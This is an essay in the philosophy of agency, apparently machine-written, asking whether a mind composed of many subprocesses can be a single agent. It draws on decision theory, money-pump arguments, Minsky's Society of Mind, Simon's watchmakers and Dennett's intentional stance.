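# Can a Mind Built from Many Subprocesses Be One Agent?

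## What agents, parts and utility functions are

An agent is a system that uses information about its surroundings to pursue goals. The standard example is a person, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists also use the word for animals, companies and some machines. All of these have parts that sometimes work against each other. When that happens, is there still one agent, and if so, what makes it one?

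A woman is still at her desk at eleven at night with accounts due in the morning. She wants to finish them, and she wants to go to bed. If two colleagues each had one of these wishes, one would stay and the other would go home, and anyone would count two agents. But the woman has only one body, which either stays or goes, and what she knows about the deadline and her own tiredness bears on that single choice. That is roughly why people count her as one agent. It is less clear whether her two wishes are small agents inside her or are no more agents than her lungs are.

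### Agents and their parts

A subprocess is any working part of a mind or other system, whether or not it has goals of its own. An example is the reflex that keeps the woman's eyes focused on the screen. A subagent is a subprocess that is also an agent, with something like beliefs and goals. The composite is the whole that the subprocesses make up, in this case the woman.

In an entry on subagents for the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, Kaj Sotala allows for either view of her wishes. They may act with some independence, or they may be passive. For instance, they may be two sets of beliefs that one system consults at different moments, so she thinks of the deadline at ten past eleven and of how badly she works when tired five minutes later. If her wishes are only passive in this way, she does not contain a second agent.

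Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "agent" much more loosely. They treat both people and neural networks as composites, and their examples of subagents are the desires to eat, to sleep and to play. They define an agent mathematically as a probability distribution over outcomes that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent favours. Almost any steady tendency counts as an agent under this definition. That is convenient for proving theorems about how tendencies combine, but it assumes an answer to the question that the woman's case leaves open.

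The standard philosophical conception of agency, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties it to intentional action, which is roughly action for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the attitudes this requires. Christian List drops the language requirement in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He defines an intentional agent as anything that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires, so a company can qualify. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count even bacteria as agents. Their "minimal" agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that regulates its exchanges with that environment to keep itself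 in existence. It needs no mental representations, but it does need a metabolism, so no present machine qualifies. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders treat agency as a matter of degree, grading systems by how far they interact with their surroundings, act autonomously and adapt, as summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026).

All of these fit the loose definition of an agent as a system that uses information to direct its behaviour towards goals, though this definition leaves borderline cases undecided. It excludes things that merely hold together. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) gives a mathematical test for when a pattern in space and time forms a single entity: every part of it must make every other part more probable. Living things tend to pass because half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles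 also pass, as Biehl points out, but they are not agents. So whatever makes the woman one thing, she also needs perception, action and goals to be one agent.

Agency, as the term is used here, does not include consciousness, meaning subjective experience. On List's account, a system could in principle have beliefs, goals and control over its actions without experiencing anything, and another could have experiences without making any choices. Some philosophers hold that agency requires consciousness, but they would have to argue for that separately.

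### Preferences and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Decision theory replaces the vague word "goal" with preferences, which are comparisons between options. A ≽ B means that an agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. Some options are lotteries. A lottery leads to one of several outcomes, each with a known probability, and an outcome can itself be a lottery.

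In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern picked out four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank every pair, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
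- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. For any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" ≽ "B with probability p, otherwise C".

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking for a modest gain, such as a tiny risk of death for ten dollars. This sounds wrong to many people at first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that people take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

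Independence causes more trouble in practice. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like these. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice you can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble. Within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so by independence the prize on those tickets should make no difference. People who switch violate the axiom, and many of them don't think they have made a mistake.

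What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is this. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that lottery L ends in outcome O₁, and so on. The function u is the agent's utility function. It is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as temperature scales are. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

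The woman at her desk can show where the numbers come from. Suppose the best outcome tonight is that she finishes by midnight and sleeps well, and the worst is that she falls asleep over the keyboard with the accounts undone. Give these utilities 1 and 0. Going to bed now lies somewhere between. Staying up is a gamble on the best and the worst, so ask how good the odds must be before she takes it. At a 90% chance of the best outcome she stays up; at 20% she goes to bed. By continuity there is a point at which she is indifferent, and suppose it is 60%. Then

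u(bed now) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Suppose the same method gives a utility of 0.3 for finishing at three in the morning. We can then use the theorem to predict a choice she hasn't been offered. A coin toss between the best outcome and finishing at three has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Going to bed has utility 0.6, so if she satisfies the axioms, she will choose the coin toss.

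The figure 0.6 has meaning only relative to the scale. If the worst outcome were set at 10 and the best at 60, bed would be at 40 and all her choices would be the same. No one can compare her 0.6 with another person's, because the method doesn't relate one person's scale to another's.

The theorem also doesn't imply that she has any such number in her head. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. The administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no available option falls between. These choices are consistent with any price per life between those two figures. The administrator may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repugnant. In the theorem's sense, having a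 utility function means having preferences with a certain pattern. The axioms place no conditions on how many parts produce that pattern or how they do it.

### A money pump

The best-known argument that preferences should have this pattern concerns cycles, which break transitivity. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example. A man drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. He cannot taste the difference a single lump makes, and when he cannot taste a difference he prefers less sugar, for his health. So he prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give one lump a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one.

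Suppose he will pay a penny for any swap to a cup he prefers, and he starts with one lump. A trader offers him the cup with three lumps for a penny, and he accepts. The trader then offers to replace three lumps with two for another penny, and he accepts. Finally, the trader offers to replace two lumps with one for a third penny, and he accepts again. He now holds the cup he began with and is three pennies poorer, and the trader can start again. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave the agent worse off.

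The man can easily avoid being exploited, though, if he knows what offers are coming and reasons backwards. At the last offer he would pay to return to one lump, so accepting the middle offer means ending up with one lump and three pennies down. He would rather stop at three lumps and one penny down. He therefore takes the first swap and refuses the next, having paid a penny for a cup he prefers to the original.

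Gustafsson answers with a money pump that works against someone with foresight. The trader first asks for a penny to go away, which would leave the man with his one lump. If the man refuses, the trader will offer him two lumps for free, and if he refuses again, three lumps for free. Any acceptance ends the dealing. The man reasons backward from the last offer, where he would take three lumps over one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and he would take two. So at the start he is choosing between paying a penny to keep one lump and getting two lumps for free. He prefers the first, so he pays. His foresight leads him to do this, though he could have kept his cup for nothing by refusing all three times. In a longer version of the scheme, he loses over a million dollars.

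This seems to me a good argument that something is wrong with cyclic preferences.

The man may still be an agent. The trader's scheme works only if the man has goals, knows what is on offer and acts on both, because nobody can money-pump a system whose swaps are unrelated to its preferences.

### Two separate claims

One might doubt that a mind built from many subprocesses is an agent for two different reasons: it has parts, or it has no stable utility function. A stable utility function is a single one that fits an agent's choices across times and situations.

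The way people use the word "agent" gives some support to the doubt about utility functions. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes agents as systems that choose actions to maximise some utility function. It traces the usual justification to theorems according to which a system that doesn't do this wastes resources or can be exploited. If that description is a definition, then anything without a utility function is not an agent, however clever it is.

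The two claims are easy to confuse because parts with different goals can, but do not always, prevent the whole from having a utility function. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* asks how a mind made of subagents can behave coherently when many ways of combining several agents' preferences, such as majority voting, produce no consistent ordering.

A chess program has one routine that finds the legal moves and another that scores the resulting positions. In the version List describes, it plays whichever move an objective function rates best, so it has both parts and a utility function. List would not call it an agent for that reason alone, since a rule leading from each board position to the next describes it just as well without mentioning choice. The example shows only that a system with parts can also have a utility function. Economists assume the same combination when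 they model a firm, with its staff and departments, as a single maximiser of profit.

The coffee drinker has parts but no utility function. His sweet tooth and his concern for his health, combined with his inability to taste a one-lump difference, make his preferences among three cups cyclic. Describing the outcomes more finely could give him a utility function, since "one lump when three were on offer" and "one lump when two were on offer" would then be different outcomes with different utilities. But if there were no limit on such redescription, any series of choices would fit some utility function, and having one would mean nothing. Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. If the coffee drinker's three cups remain three outcomes, he has no utility function over them. He is still an agent in the loose sense,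 because he pursues goals using what he knows, but he is not one in Wentworth's sense, at least where coffee is concerned.

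## Why having parts does not exclude agency

Many philosophers have held that a thinking thing cannot have parts. If they were right, and if agents have to think, then no agent could consist of subprocesses, and the woman at her desk would have no parts, although she seems to. Their arguments are more about thought and consciousness than about agency, but they are the best-known reasons for believing that something with parts cannot be an agent.

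### The argument that a thinker must be simple

In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), René Descartes argued that mind and body are completely different things. He held that any body can be divided, at least in imagination, but he could find no parts in himself when he considered himself purely as a thinking thing. Losing a foot, he wrote, takes nothing away from the mind. He foresaw the objection that willing, understanding and perceiving might be parts of the mind, and replied that the same mind does all of them.

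Descartes is right that a mind can have several powers, such as willing and understanding, without having several parts. A kitchen knife can cut and reflect light, but we don't infer that it has a separate part for each. The mind may still have parts, though. Descartes concluded that it doesn't because he looked inward and found none, but introspection doesn't reveal everything in us. For example, we have a reflex that keeps our eyes focused, and we can't find it by looking inward.

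In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a person could walk into it like a mill. In the passage, which Carrie Figdor quotes in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the visitor finds only parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception.

Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and defender of Newton's physics, tried to turn this kind of intuition into a proof in pamphlets he exchanged with the freethinker Anthony Collins in 1707 and 1708 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anthony Collins*, 2003). Clarke imagined three hundred particles, each a mile from the next, and said nobody would think they make up one conscious being. If the particles were brought together until they touched, he argued, they would still be as distinct as before, so no arrangement of them could make one conscious being.

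Clarke relied on the principle that whatever real property a material whole has, its parts have too, in proportion. The height of a wall, for example, is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. If a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to be the sum of the consciousnesses of its particles, which Clarke thought absurd. He concluded that only a soul with no parts could be conscious.

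Collins answered Clarke with examples of wholes that have powers their parts lack. A rose can produce a sweet smell in us, though none of its particles can do so alone. The parts of a clock differ from one another, and together they do what none of them does separately. The pieces of a divided eye still have size and perhaps motion, but the slightest change to an eye's parts can end its power to see. In the 1707 pamphlet that Barham and Keck excerpt in *Does Matter Think?*, Collins also accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance. Clarke, he said, knew of no powers of matter except those that add up as sizes do, and inferred that there were no others.

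Clarke replied that the smell is in the person who smells the rose, and that the eye's "power" is only a name for the motions of its parts. Robin Attfield, in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (1977), thinks that Collins's case looks weak, given what the two men agreed on. Collins granted that the powers of a whole are of the same general kind as the powers of its parts. For example, a ball can be round though its parts are not, but the parts do have shapes. He then had to say that consciousness is a kind of motion, which few readers found plausible. His best argument was that Clarke's soul would have parts as well, because Clarke seems to have believed that souls take up space, and whatever takes up space is divisible, at least by God. Historians still disagree about who won. Marleen Rozemond thinks Clarke did, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends a reading on which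 Collins conceded nothing that mattered.

This matters much less for agency than for the soul. Clarke could admit that the parts of an eye, properly arranged, guide a hand to a cup when no single part could. He would deny only that this ability is a real property over and above the motions of the parts. But being an agent, in the loose sense, may well be a matter of how motions are organised. A follower of Clarke could therefore allow that a composite is an agent while denying that it is conscious.

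In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called a sharper form of this argument the strongest of its kind (its "Achilles"). Several things acting together can produce one outward effect, as when all the parts of a body move and the body moves, but a thought seems different. If a composite thinks, each part holds part of the thought, and only all the parts together hold the whole. But if you give each word of a verse to a different person, nobody has thought the verse. So a whole thought seems to need a thinker without parts.

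This argument wrongly infers that a thinker must be simple, meaning without parts, because it is one thinker. The thought of a verse is one thought, though it contains many words. Kant replied that its unity is collective, and that nothing in the concept of a thought rules out its depending on many things acting together, as the motion of a body does. Experience can't show that a thinker must be simple either, because it shows only how things are, not that they must be so.

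Each person in the example holds one word and doesn't interact with the others, much like Clarke's particles a mile apart. They don't think the verse because nothing brings the words together. When the woman at her desk decides whether to go to bed, the deadline and her tiredness both have to affect the same decision. Whatever carries the two pieces of information must therefore be connected, but it can still have parts.

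Kant also explained why the argument tempts people. We can imagine a thinking being only by putting ourselves in its place, and then we find an "I" that we can't share out among several subjects. But this "I" is simple because it means no more than "whatever is doing the thinking", which has too little content to divide. The idea can be simple without the thinker being simple. Kant thought that this kind of reasoning could not settle whether thinkers have parts.

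### How mindless parts build a tower

Even if the argument for simplicity fails, it may still be hard to see how parts that know nothing could make up something that knows what it is doing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked through an example in the chapter *The World of Blocks* in *The Society of Mind* (1986). A child is building a tower, and a part of the child's mind called Builder is in control.

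A later chapter, *Hierarchies*, explains that Builder only turns on three other parts, Begin, Add and End, and does no physical work itself. Add calls on Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it on top. These rely on further parts. See has to recognise blocks of any colour and size, even in bad light or half hidden behind other things. Grasp closes the hand, and Move takes the arm through the air without knocking the tower or hitting the child in the face. Below these are the parts that work the muscles of the arm, hand and finger joints. The routine continues until End signals that the tower is finished.

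The parts cannot work in isolation. If Find picked out any block that See had recognised, it would sometimes pick one from the bottom of the tower, and Grasp would pull it out. Find has to choose a block that is still free, and which blocks are free depends on what has been built so far.

Someone watching Builder from outside would say that it knows how to build a tower, but someone looking inside would see a few switches that turn one another on and off. According to *The World of Blocks*, the skill is in no single part, and explaining it requires describing how the parts are connected as well as what each one does separately. This seems to me a good reply to Leibniz, at least as far as behaviour goes. A visitor who looked at the parts of the mill one by one would miss the skill, but a visitor who traced which part set off which, and under what conditions, would learn how a tower gets built.

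Minsky's vocabulary can mislead here, because Minsky calls subprocesses such as Find and Grasp "agents" and calls a group of them that does a job an "agency". Most of these subprocesses have nothing like beliefs or goals, so they are not agents even in the loose sense. Builder itself is a doubtful case. It works towards a tower and depends on information about blocks, but it makes no plans, doesn't choose which parts to use and can't cope with an accident. If the tower started to sway, Builder as described would add another block, whereas a child may wonder whether the base is too narrow or the last block went on too roughly.

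The example came from a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s, which used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures of children's blocks. Push Singh recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) that no single method of seeing worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the image without also using knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. It eventually took hundreds of small programs to do the task. Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", carrying one context with it wherever it went. Minsky and Papert came to think that such a problem solver would be overwhelmed by the number of small tasks involved in picking up a block.

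The robot shows that mindless parts can copy a tower of blocks. It is much weaker evidence that human minds work this way, and Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory. Minsky suggests that Descartes found no parts when he examined his own mind because we learn skills such as stacking and grasping in early childhood, forget how we learned them, and build others on top of them. By adulthood, they feel like common sense. I find this plausible, but it is only a conjecture about Descartes.

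### Little people in the head

Someone might object that this explains nothing. If the child sees the blocks because a part called See sees them, we still have to explain how See does it. Philosophers call an imaginary little person in the head a homunculus. If each homunculus needs another inside it to see, the series never ends. Minsky compares such a theory to a famous nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside it.

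Daniel Dennett's answer was to make the little people at each level less clever than those above them. In a 1978 passage that he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008), a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. These are still quite clever, so the programmer divides their jobs among smaller, less clever subsystems, and keeps dividing until each part needs only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to. A simple machine can do that, so the regress ends. William Lycan, in a passage that Figdor quotes, made the same point with a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the whole.

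The view, known as homuncular functionalism, explains an ability of the whole by the organised work of parts that each have less ability. For the woman at her desk, the explanation might start with a part that estimates how long the accounts will take, a part that registers tiredness and a part that compares the two. The comparing part needs no judgement of its own if it only receives two signals and passes on the stronger.

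Figdor objects to the rule that parts must be less clever than the whole. Scientists often attribute the same ability to a part as to the whole and still explain something. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. In psychology, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto designed a mathematical model of learning by prediction to apply to both whole animals and groups of nerve cells inside them. Later researchers used it to simulate real patterns of neural activity. An explanation that repeats an ability at a lower level may be incomplete, but Figdor denies that it is empty.

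If that is right, Dennett's rule is stricter than necessary. The regress stops if the series eventually reaches parts with no intelligence. A brain that predicts may contain cell assemblies that also predict, provided that these don't contain smaller predictors without end.

Dennett revised this picture in 2008 because he had come to think that "committee" suggested too much order. A computer's circuits get all the power they need and have nothing to gain or lose, whereas nerve cells, he now thought, compete for energy, raw materials and influence over their neighbours. He concluded that he had stopped taking the mind apart at least one step too early, because a nerve cell is itself something like a small agent with needs, though not a conscious one. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that this revision may have larger consequences than Dennett seemed to recognise. It distinguishes being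 clever from having needs, which the original picture did not. An adding circuit has neither cleverness nor needs, while a nerve cell, on this view, has needs without being clever. The series still ends, however, and it is still the whole animal that looks for food and runs from danger.

### The argument from internal parts

With this in place, the argument that parts do not exclude agency is short:

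1. Every intelligence has internal parts.
2. Some intelligences are agents.
3. So some agents have internal parts.
4. So having internal parts does not by itself exclude agency.

Step 3 follows because any intelligence that makes premise 2 true also falls under premise 1. Step 4 follows because "parts exclude agency" means that nothing with parts is an agent, and one example of an agent with parts refutes that.

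Premise 1 is therefore much stronger than the conclusion needs. If Clarke was right about souls, or if there is a God without parts, Premise 1 is false. The conclusion would still hold as long as at least one agent has parts, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that no agent does.

It is hard to exclude things with parts from agency on any of the usual accounts. If agency requires language, as Davidson thought, then the agents we know of are people, whose brains have many working parts. Clarke would say that the real agent is the soul and the brain is only its instrument, but his argument for this depends on his principle about wholes. If agency requires a metabolism, then bacteria qualify, and a metabolism consists of many chemical processes. On the loose definition, even the block-copying robot may count, since it took in information about a structure and moved its hand to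 build a copy. Its makers wrote the hundreds of programs that ran it and had no reason to think that it also contained a soul without parts.

The words "by itself" matter in step 4. A composite may fail to be an agent for many reasons, and the argument shows only that having parts is not one of them. Similarly, being made of planks doesn't stop something from being a boat, but planks that nobody has joined together are not a boat.

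### Why to expect parts in anything complex

The conclusion does not depend on premise 1, but there are good reasons to think the premise is at least roughly true. The best known comes from Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

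If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus has about a 43 in a million chance of completing a watch he has started (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Hora completes a unit of ten about nine times in ten, though he needs 111 units for each watch: a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

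That figure is too high, as Jerome Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains in notes for a course at MIT. Simon compared the work that each man loses per interruption, when he needed the work lost per assembly. To get the right answer, let p be the chance of an interruption at each step and S(k) the average number of steps it takes to complete a unit of k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and before every attempt the watchmaker must have the other k − 1 parts in place. So

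S(k) = [1 + S(k − 1)] / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0,

and this works out to

S(k) = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1] / p.

If the chance of interruption at each step is 0.01, Tempus needs an average of 2,316,257 steps to finish a watch of 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each unit of ten, or about 1,174 for the 111 units in a watch. Hora is therefore about 1,973 times as fast, roughly half Simon's estimate of 4,000.

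Simon said that nobody should take the estimate seriously as biology, because its assumptions are unrealistic. His point, which does not depend on the exact number, was that evolution can build something complex much faster if there are stable forms along the way. Of the complex things that might have existed, those with parts inside parts are the ones that had time to evolve.

He thought that problem-solving works similarly. Opening a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average by trial and error. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes only about five hundred, because the burglar can settle one dial before moving to the next. A solver that can recognise partial results has the same kind of advantage, which gives some reason to expect intelligent systems to break their work into parts.

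Simon also illustrated how such parts behave by imagining a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room is at nearly one temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. In such a system, which Simon called nearly decomposable, each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods the others affect it only through something like their average.

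The reflex that focuses the woman's eyes may be an example. From one second to the next, it works independently of the accounts. By midnight it works less well because she is tired, but which page of the accounts tired her makes little difference. If Simon is right, we should expect parts that largely run by themselves in any complex evolved system, including those that everybody counts as agents. So finding such parts in a mind is no evidence that the mind isn't an agent.

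Having parts isn't evidence that a system is an agent, either. Simon says that even diamonds and gases count as hierarchies in his broad sense. Saltzer lists complex systems that don't fit the hierarchical pattern well, such as the weather and the early World Wide Web, and suggests that recent designs may not have existed long enough for anything like evolution to sort them into levels. But the weather and the Web still have parts, which is all premise 1 requires.

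### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that might seem intelligent despite having almost no inner workings. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line of it. It could converse about chess or grief for the whole hour. Block thought it would have no intelligence, because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

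Nobody could build it, because even with only a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns would need a list of 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But readers might take premise 1, that every intelligence has internal parts, to cover possible intelligences as well as actual ones.

If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, it is no exception to premise 1. It even suggests that intelligence requires the right inner organisation, and therefore parts. Someone who judges intelligence purely by behaviour might think Block is wrong. But even if he is, the machine has a list, a search routine and a printer, so it has parts in the thin sense of premise 1, although they don't divide up the thinking as Builder's do. If these didn't count as parts of its intelligence, the machine would be an exception to premise 1, but the conclusion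 would survive because people and bacteria would still be composite agents.

The machine is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents from their behaviour alone, as with Dennett's intentional stance, which is roughly the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. If each entry in the list counts as a part, the machine has an enormous number of parts, and they do almost nothing together. We can therefore learn very little about whether a system is an agent by counting its parts.

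### Inferences between parts and wholes

The fallacy of composition is to assume that a whole must have whatever property its parts have. The fallacy of division is to assume that the parts must have whatever property the whole has. Neither inference is always wrong. If every brick in a wall is made of clay, the bricks together are made of clay, and if a wall weighs less than a ton, so does each brick. Attfield points out that even inferences about size require knowing how the parts fit together. The lengths of a pneumatic drill's parts don't add up to the length of the drill when its bit is retracted.

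We can't safely infer what a whole knows or wants from what its parts know or want, or the reverse. "None of the switches in Builder knows anything, so Builder can't know anything" commits the fallacy of composition, and Clarke's argument about particles relies on a principle that would allow this inference. "The woman wants to finish the accounts, so some part of her wants to finish the accounts" commits the fallacy of division. There may be such a part, but we would need evidence about how she works inside to know. Peter Hacker and Max Bennett go further and hold that it makes no sense to apply words such as "believes" or "decides" to parts of a person. Figdor reports Dennett's reply that the parts have only something like half-beliefs or quasi-decisions. Figdor thinks this concedes too much, and that science has to find out whether a part of a brain really predicts or remembers.

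The argument from internal parts involves neither mistake. Its premise is that some agents have parts. It implies nothing about whether those parts are agents, or whether other things with parts are.

Falandays and colleagues have defended a much stronger thesis, also associated with the biologist Michael Levin, that all intelligence is collective intelligence. *Notes on Compositional Agency* summarises this as the claim that every intelligent system is a collective of suitably coordinated subsystems, which must themselves be intelligent. Premise 1 requires only that minds have parts, and would be true even if every part were no more intelligent than a switch.

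Taken literally, the stronger thesis runs into the homunculus regress. If every intelligence has intelligent parts, then those parts have intelligent parts too, without end, which can't be true of a brain with finitely many working parts. The notes suggest Levin means that there is no sharp line between intelligence and its absence, and that a system's parts are only slightly less intelligent than the system itself. If a person scored 100 on some scale of intelligence and each level of parts scored one point less than the level above, the hundredth level down would score zero. This version of the thesis is compatible with Dennett's answer to the regress, but adds that each step down is small. That is a claim about how actual minds are built, and Minsky's description of Builder, in which a few simple switches make up a skill, gives some reason to doubt that it always holds.

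People who accept a gradual scale may still want to know which parts count as subagents. The notes report Richard Ngo's suggestion that a subagent must respond strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its own purposes. Find and Grasp clearly fail this test, while a political faction in a government would often pass it. A nerve cell competing for influence, as Dennett imagines it, is somewhere in between, but I doubt that the argument about parts and agency depends on how we classify it.

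### Arrangements that do exclude agency

A critic can accept all of this and say that it misses the point, since few people today think that parts as such exclude agency. Critics worry about particular kinds of division, such as parts that pursue different goals or don't share what they know, or a whole that cannot settle on one course of action. If only the woman's wish for bed moved her legs and only her wish to finish the accounts moved her hands, with nothing to reconcile the two wishes, it would be odd to say that one agent was deciding what to do.

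I think the critic is right about this, and that anyone who accepts Collins's answer to Clarke has to agree. Collins said that arrangement makes the difference between a heap of parts and a clock. If so, a bad arrangement can leave you with a heap. So there is a serious question about how many agents there are when surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. The researcher Eric Drexler's doubt that a set of separate AI services would add up to one agent is a serious objection for the same reason. Pointing out that ordinary minds have parts too doesn't answer either of them.

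The argument from internal parts does not show that every collection is an agent, even when all its members are agents. Thirty strangers at a bus stop are all agents, each of whom wants to get somewhere and knows something about the timetable, but the group as a whole is not trying to get anywhere.

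## Tests for when many parts make one agent

Suppose the thirty strangers at the bus stop hear that the last bus has broken down. They pool their money, choose one person to find a coach, and agree to take whatever that person can get. The group has the same members as before, but it now makes sense to say that it is trying to get home. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for when many parts make one agent. The tests give different results for thermostats and termite colonies, and each either counts something that hardly seems an agent or excludes something that does seem like one.

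### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, which is mostly the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. Then you work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get it.

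Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. The number of parts doesn't matter, so a group can qualify as easily as a person. Someone who knows that the stranded passengers want to get home and that the coach company closes at midnight can predict that the group will ring before then, without knowing who will make the call.

The intentional stance also works to some extent on clams, chess computers and thermostats. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. The most awkward case is a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern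 wouldn't move and made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people and animals, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict their behaviour.

That reply seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street by following the particles, and so would not need the intentional stance to predict us. Dennett thinks these Martians would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. Martians who only calculated the movements would not see that they all amount to the same order. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

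*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses a similar idea to separate animals from thermostats. It points out that an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation is likely to cover just those behaviours. They belong together because in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying that it "wants" something doesn't unify its behaviour any more than the mechanism already does.

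Dennett treats the difference between a simple thermostat and a real believer as one of degree. The same thermostat could be connected to a water tank or a train and control the water level or the speed, so its "beliefs" are barely about heat. If you gave it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would work in fewer other places. Its inner states would have to match its surroundings closely, so a test of behaviour also puts some limits on what the system can be like inside.

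Those limits are loose, however. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list, would be easy to predict from the intentional stance for as long as its conversation lasted. The stance also doesn't always determine how many agents there are. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person can be about equally good and better than all the others. If you could predict the tired accountant's evening equally well by treating her as one agent who keeps changing her mind or as two who take turns, on this view there may be no further fact about which she is.

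### List and Pettit's three conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit judge whether a system is an agent by what goes on inside it. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out the three conditions from their book *Group Agency* (2011), which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both kinds of state and act on them. They think companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all three conditions.

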